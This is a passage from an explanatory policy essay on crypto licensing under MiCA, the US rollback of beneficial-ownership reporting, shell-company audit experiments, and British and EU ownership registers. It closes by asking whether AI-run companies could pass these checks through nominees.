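
### The European licensing rule

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to exchanges and similar firms since 30 December 2024. A firm that wants to serve EU residents needs a licence from one member state, and that licence covers all 27. The firm must have its registered office in a member state where it does some of its business, be effectively managed from inside the EU, and have at least one director who lives in the EU. Firms that were already operating had until July 2026 at the latest to obtain a licence.

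A foreign firm may serve an EU resident without a licence only if the customer approached it entirely on their own initiative, and advertising to Europeans rules this out. Binance's Abu Dhabi licences therefore did not give it access to the European market, and in January 2026 it said it had applied for a European licence in Greece.

Europe can regulate crypto companies that serve its customers without the Cayman Islands or Abu Dhabi changing their laws, much as ports can inspect foreign-registered ships. MiCA does not cover fully decentralized services with no intermediary, but few businesses that need to attract European customers can operate that way.

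### American policy since 2025

The United States did more than any other country to change Binance's conduct, but under President Trump it has withdrawn much of its pressure on the company. In May 2025 the SEC dropped its 2023 lawsuit against Binance. On 23 October Trump pardoned Zhao, and the White House described the prosecution as part of the Biden administration's "war on cryptocurrency". Critics pointed out that MGX had paid for its $2 billion stake in Binance with a dollar-linked coin issued by World Liberty Financial, which Trump's family partly owns. The White House denied any conflict of interest.

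No later president can revoke the pardon, and the SEC dropped its case with prejudice, so it cannot sue again over the same claims. The pardon covered only Zhao, so Binance's guilty plea still stands.

The United States has also been trying to attract crypto companies through regulation, much as Abu Dhabi has. Trump had promised to make the country the "crypto capital of the planet", and in July 2025 he signed the GENIUS Act, which created a federal licensing system for issuers of dollar-linked coins. The act also extends American control over coins issued abroad, because it will eventually bar American exchanges from offering a foreign issuer's coin unless the issuer can carry out lawful American orders to freeze it.

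The U.S. position on CARF is similarly mixed. A joint statement published by the U.S. Treasury aimed for information exchanges to begin by 2027. The OECD's June 2025 list gave 2028 for the United States, and Sumsub now gives 2029. Yet EY's *White House recommendations could significantly affect reporting of digital asset transactions* (2025) says that a July 2025 White House report recommended joining, arguing that this would discourage Americans from moving their assets to crypto exchanges abroad. A country that wants to attract crypto exchanges has its own reason to support CARF, which removes the tax advantage of offshore exchanges.

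American pressure lapsed, at least for Zhao and for firms facing civil suits, because an election changed what the government wanted. Havens gained less from this than they might have in 2018, because Europe kept licensing exchanges, the Travel Rule spread to more countries, and American exchanges must still check their customers' identities.

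## Anonymous companies and the United States as a haven

American states usually don't ask who owns the companies they register, although American cryptocurrency exchanges have to identify their customers. LoPucki's warning about companies run by software depended partly on the premise that governments cannot tell who controls the entities they charter. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested a similar premise by trying to buy anonymous companies around the world. They had more success in rich countries than in the classic offshore havens.

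### Shopping for a company by e-mail

FATF's standards require governments to be able to find out promptly who really owns or controls a company. When the three researchers began, hardly any company registry held that information, so governments had to get it from incorporation firms, which file the papers for new companies and often act as their registered agents. If a firm never asks its customer for identification, the police can't get it from the firm later.

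Findley, Nielson and Sharman report in *Global Shell Games* that they sent 7,466 e-mails to 3,773 such firms in 182 countries, mostly in 2010 and 2011. They posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted a company to limit their liability, reduce their taxes and keep their affairs confidential. Each consultant asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. The researchers bought nothing and ended each exchange by saying they no longer needed a company.

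Each firm received a randomly chosen version of the e-mail, so average differences in the replies should reflect the e-mail rather than the type of firm. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. In another, he lived in a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and advised on government procurement, a field notorious for bribery. In a third, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Yemen, Pakistan or Palestine who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, which international guidelines treated as a warning sign of terrorist financing. In other versions, he mentioned FATF's rule or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

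A firm passed if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, usually a passport. Of the firms that replied, 48% offered a company without asking for this, and 22% asked for no identification at all.

The suspicious profiles made surprisingly little difference. These are the results for the international sample, which included only a few American firms:

| Customer | Firms that did not reply | Replies asking for certified ID | Replies asking for no ID |
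|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk baseline | 45% | 34% | 16% |
| Corruption risk | 54% | 33% | 19% |
| Terrorist-financing risk | 58% | 37% | 13% |
| Offer of extra payment | 50% | 28% | 12% |

The remaining replies were refusals or requests for weaker proof, such as an uncertified copy. Findley and his co-authors stress that the corruption profile significantly reduced compliance, but they counted compliance as a share of all e-mails sent. Most of the drop came from firms that didn't answer, and some of them may have been avoiding a customer they distrusted. The firms that answered the supposed Uzbek consultant asked for certified ID about as often as those that answered the Swede. That is still a poor result, because the rules call for closer checks on risky customers.

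Telling firms about FATF's rule had no measurable effect, so ignorance of the rule was probably not the main problem. But mentioning the IRS to American firms cut the share of e-mails that produced an offer of an anonymous company from 11.1% to 7.6%.

### Why the havens did better

The researchers calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, to be offered a company without showing any ID. The number was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich ones. A companion study by Allred, Findley and colleagues, *Anonymous shell companies*, used data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries and also found that firms in rich countries complied significantly less than those in havens or developing countries.

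American firms were among the worst at checking customers' identity. Only 10 of the 1,722 in a separate American sample asked for certified identification. Of those that replied, 41.5% asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% internationally, and firms in Wyoming, Delaware and Nevada were among the most willing to sell an untraceable company. In Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*, Sharman recounts how a journalist from NPR, the American public radio network, bought one company in Belize and another in Delaware in 2012. The Belize firm insisted on identification, while the Delaware firm asked no questions.

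About 77% of the e-mails to the American sample got no answer. The firms could have stayed silent out of caution, so the researchers sent them a harmless note asking whether they were still in business. Because 92% ignored that as well, most of them probably never answer strangers.

The havens had a practical reason to comply, because rich countries had spent years pressing them to license incorporation firms and inspect their customer files. Most American states, by contrast, let anyone set up as an incorporation firm without a licence. None of the firms approached in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered an anonymous company. LoPucki's premise is therefore too strong for governments in general. A government can usually learn who is behind a company if it requires someone to ask and checks that they do. Poorer countries did this better than rich ones, so expense can't be the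 main obstacle.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 e-mails. The share of e-mails that produced an offer without any ID rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that led to a request for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. Many countries had tightened their ownership rules in the decade between the two rounds, but there was no sign that anonymous companies had become harder to buy. The researchers call their conclusions tentative because the second round used a different pool of firms.

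### What the Corporate Transparency Act required

Congress tried to solve the problem of anonymous American companies without regulating incorporation firms. The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in January 2021, required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FATF had rated the United States non-compliant on company ownership in 2016, and raised the rating in 2024 largely because of the act.

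Reporting began in January 2024. A company had to name every individual who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it, and give each person's date of birth, home address and passport or driving licence number, with an image of the document. The three programmers in Toronto each own a third of their Delaware LLC, so it would have had to report these details for all of them.

The act exempted banks, listed companies and nonprofits, along with firms that had more than 20 employees, over $5 million in revenue and a physical presence in the country. Small and inactive companies had to report because most anonymous companies are small or inactive. The penalty for failing to report had reached $606 a day by early 2025, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2025). The data was available to police and regulators but not to the public.

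Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues (2026), in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, put the number of companies covered by the reporting law at about 32 million. Many of their owners first heard of the law shortly before the deadline.

Opponents argued in court that Congress had no power to demand this information, because forming a company is a matter for the states. A federal judge in Alabama agreed in March 2024, but the ruling protected only the plaintiffs. In December 2024, a judge in Texas suspended the law nationwide, four weeks before most companies had to file. Appeals judges lifted the suspension and then restored it, and the Supreme Court lifted it again in January 2025, but a second Texas order kept the requirement on hold until February. The government won the Alabama case on appeal in December 2025, but by then it had stopped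 enforcing the law against American companies.

### The exemption for American companies

The Treasury announced on 2 March 2025 that it would not penalize American citizens or companies for failing to report. CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* (2026) reports that a comedian had begged Elon Musk, then leading the administration's cost-cutting drive, to get the rule scrapped, and that Musk replied the day before the announcement that he could look into it. The timing suggests some influence but doesn't prove it, and small-business groups had been campaigning against the law for much longer. NOTUS's *How Trump Came to Gut a Once-Popular Tool to Track Financial Crimes* reports that many of the rule's original advocates had already changed sides.

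An interim rule on 26 March exempted every company formed in the United States from beneficial ownership reporting. Only about 20,000 foreign companies still had to report, fewer than one in a thousand of those originally covered. The U.S. Department of the Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026. In *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), it called the change a victory for small businesses and promised to delete the information Americans had already reported.

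The exemption depends on where a company was formed, not on its owners' nationality. The Toronto programmers' Delaware LLC therefore has nothing to report, although foreigners own all of it. If they had formed a company in Ontario and registered it to do business in New York, it would have had to report all three of them. A foreigner who wants to keep their name from the Treasury is now better off forming a company in the United States than abroad. The United States also remains outside the Common Reporting Standard, so it offers foreigners privacy for their bank accounts as well as for their companies.

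Members of both parties oppose the reversal. Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, said that deleting the data violated Congress's intent. On 27 October 2026 the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in a federal court in Oregon to cancel the exemption and stop the deletion, according to The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026). In their complaint, quoted in Singh's *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules* (2026), they argue that "the executive branch cannot repeal a law by rulemaking." The Treasury replies that the act lets it exempt a class of companies if reports from them would not serve the public interest or be highly useful to investigators. Congress did grant that power, but it is hard to believe that Congress meant it to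 be used to exempt nearly every company the law covers.

Other states want the act struck down entirely. In June, more than two dozen Republican attorneys general asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to it, arguing that the power to regulate companies belongs to the states, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026). In September, the federal government asked an appeals court to vacate earlier rulings on the act's constitutionality, saying the new rule had made the cases moot.

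At the start of December 2026, the exemption was in force and the suits against it were undecided. Two local prosecutors had also sued to preserve about 15 million ownership records. FinCEN plans to delete the American data all at once, and the states say it will finish by February 2027. A later administration could restore the reporting rule without a new law, but it would have to collect the deleted records again.

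### The registers in Britain and the European Union

Britain went further than the United States and made its register public. Since 2016 most British companies have had to name the people who own more than 25% of the company or otherwise control it, and anyone can look up the names online for free.

For years, the registry published whatever companies sent it. Findley, Gullo and colleagues found one owner listed as Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and another listed as Mr XXXXXX. In *The Companies We Keep* (2018), the campaign group Global Witness counted about 4,000 owners listed as under the age of two, and five people listed as controlling more than 6,000 companies between them. The first person the authorities prosecuted for filing false information was Kevin Brewer, a businessman who had registered companies in politicians' names to show how easy it was.

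Even an unreliable register seems to have deterred some people. Money launderers had made heavy use of Scottish limited partnerships, which did not have to name their owners until the government extended the rules to them in 2017. New registrations then fell to about 80% below their 2015 peak, according to Global Witness. Some of that business probably moved to other legal forms.

Britain's company registry gained the power to question and reject suspicious filings in March 2024. In November 2025 it began to require new directors and owners to prove their identity, and existing ones had to do the same over the next year. These checks should remove the infants and invented names from the register, but they can't establish that a real person who claims to control a company actually does.

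The European Union required its members to open their registers to the public in 2018. A Luxembourg company and a businessman who feared for his family's safety challenged the publication of their details. On 22 November 2022 the European Court of Justice ruled in their favour, holding that public access seriously interfered with privacy and was not strictly necessary to fight money laundering. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public almost at once, while Denmark and some other members kept theirs open. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists and campaigners who investigate financial crime.

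The ruling didn't change what companies must report, and police, tax offices and banks can still consult the registers. But outsiders found many of the errors in the British register by downloading all of it and searching for oddities. That is much harder if they have to apply for access and explain why they need it.

### A named owner and a software manager

An AI-run company could pass all of these checks honestly, because even an accurate register records only which people own or control a company, not whether software makes its decisions. The American act covered control as well as ownership, but only control by individuals.

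Argentina's and Delaware's draft laws would require a company to disclose that software runs it, through its name or through notices to its business partners, but only if it registers under one of the new forms. British and American reporting rules would not require an ordinary company to disclose this.

Nominees are a harder problem. A nominee lends their name as a company's director or shareholder, usually for a fee, while somebody else makes the decisions. This is legal in many places and has ordinary uses, such as meeting a requirement for a local director. It becomes fraud when the company tells the register that the nominee is the real owner. In 2012 the *Guardian* and ICIJ identified 28 people who served as nominee directors of more than 21,500 companies, too many for anyone to supervise. A Wyoming incorporation firm once advertised on its website that a corporation could serve as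 "a fall guy, a servant, a good friend or a decoy".

Personal liability alone would not stop nominees from posing as the responsible human that Hoel and Aguirre want in every company. In a hypothetical case, a nominee charges each of 200 companies $500 a year to stand in, earning $100,000. In an average year, one of the companies causes $1 million of damage. The nominee is liable for it, but if he owns nothing and spends the fees as they arrive, the victim can collect almost nothing. A minimum level of assets or compulsory insurance would therefore do more than liability alone, because an insurer would want to know what the 200 companies were doing.

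Nominees can usually tell investigators who hired them, but a nominee who has dealt only with an AI agent by e-mail may not know. Investigators might then learn more by tracing who pays for the agent's computing power, although this could also be difficult if the company rents machines and pays in cryptocurrency.

### What banks and registered agents check

The strongest reply is that registers matter less than this suggests, because a company can't do much without a bank account and banks make their own enquiries. A separate FinCEN rule generally requires an American bank opening an account for a company to identify the individuals who own at least 25% of it and one person with significant responsibility for managing it. The bank then monitors payments and can close the account. The 2026 exemption left this rule in place, though Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN is legally required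 to revise it now that the register has shrunk.

*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) summarizes a study in which the same researchers set up real shell companies and asked banks for accounts. According to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, they formed 12 companies in places ranging from New Zealand to the Seychelles and Papua New Guinea, and approached about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms. Signs of terrorist financing led to more refusals and more unanswered requests. Otherwise, a company's risk profile made almost no difference to whether a bank would offer an account. About a third of the replies that requested documents did not specify that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, so a nominee's passport might have been enough.

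This is a serious weakness, but the experiment measured replies to e-mails from strangers. A bank that answers politely may still question the customer closely before it opens the account. Once the account is open, the bank will see activity that no registry sees, such as money that arrives from hundreds of pensioners and leaves the same day. The results show that banks are bad at screening customers at first contact, but not how many of the worst customers would have ended up with a working account.

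Banks also wanted the register that the Treasury is now emptying. American Banker's *CTA rollback takes away key AML tool for banks* reports that the industry's main association and several law-enforcement groups supported the reporting regime. A bank with access to the register could check what a customer said against what the company had told the government. Without it, the bank relies more on the customer's word. Randall (2026), in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*, describes widening gaps in the data that financial advisers use to check their clients.

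Registered agents could collect some of the missing information about who is behind a company, as they do in Jersey and the Cayman Islands, where the law requires them to ask for it and inspectors check their files. Delaware's draft would let the state require agents for its new AI-managed companies to check identities. For ordinary companies, the proposed ENABLERS Act would have extended anti-money-laundering duties to American incorporation firms, but the Senate left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2022.

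Neither a bank nor an agent normally has to find out whether software makes a company's decisions. The American banking rule comes closest, since it requires the bank to identify a person with significant responsibility for managing the company. The company can name a nominee, which would be harder if the bank also required proof that this person could stop the software and reverse its payments, but no banking regulator appears to require such proof.
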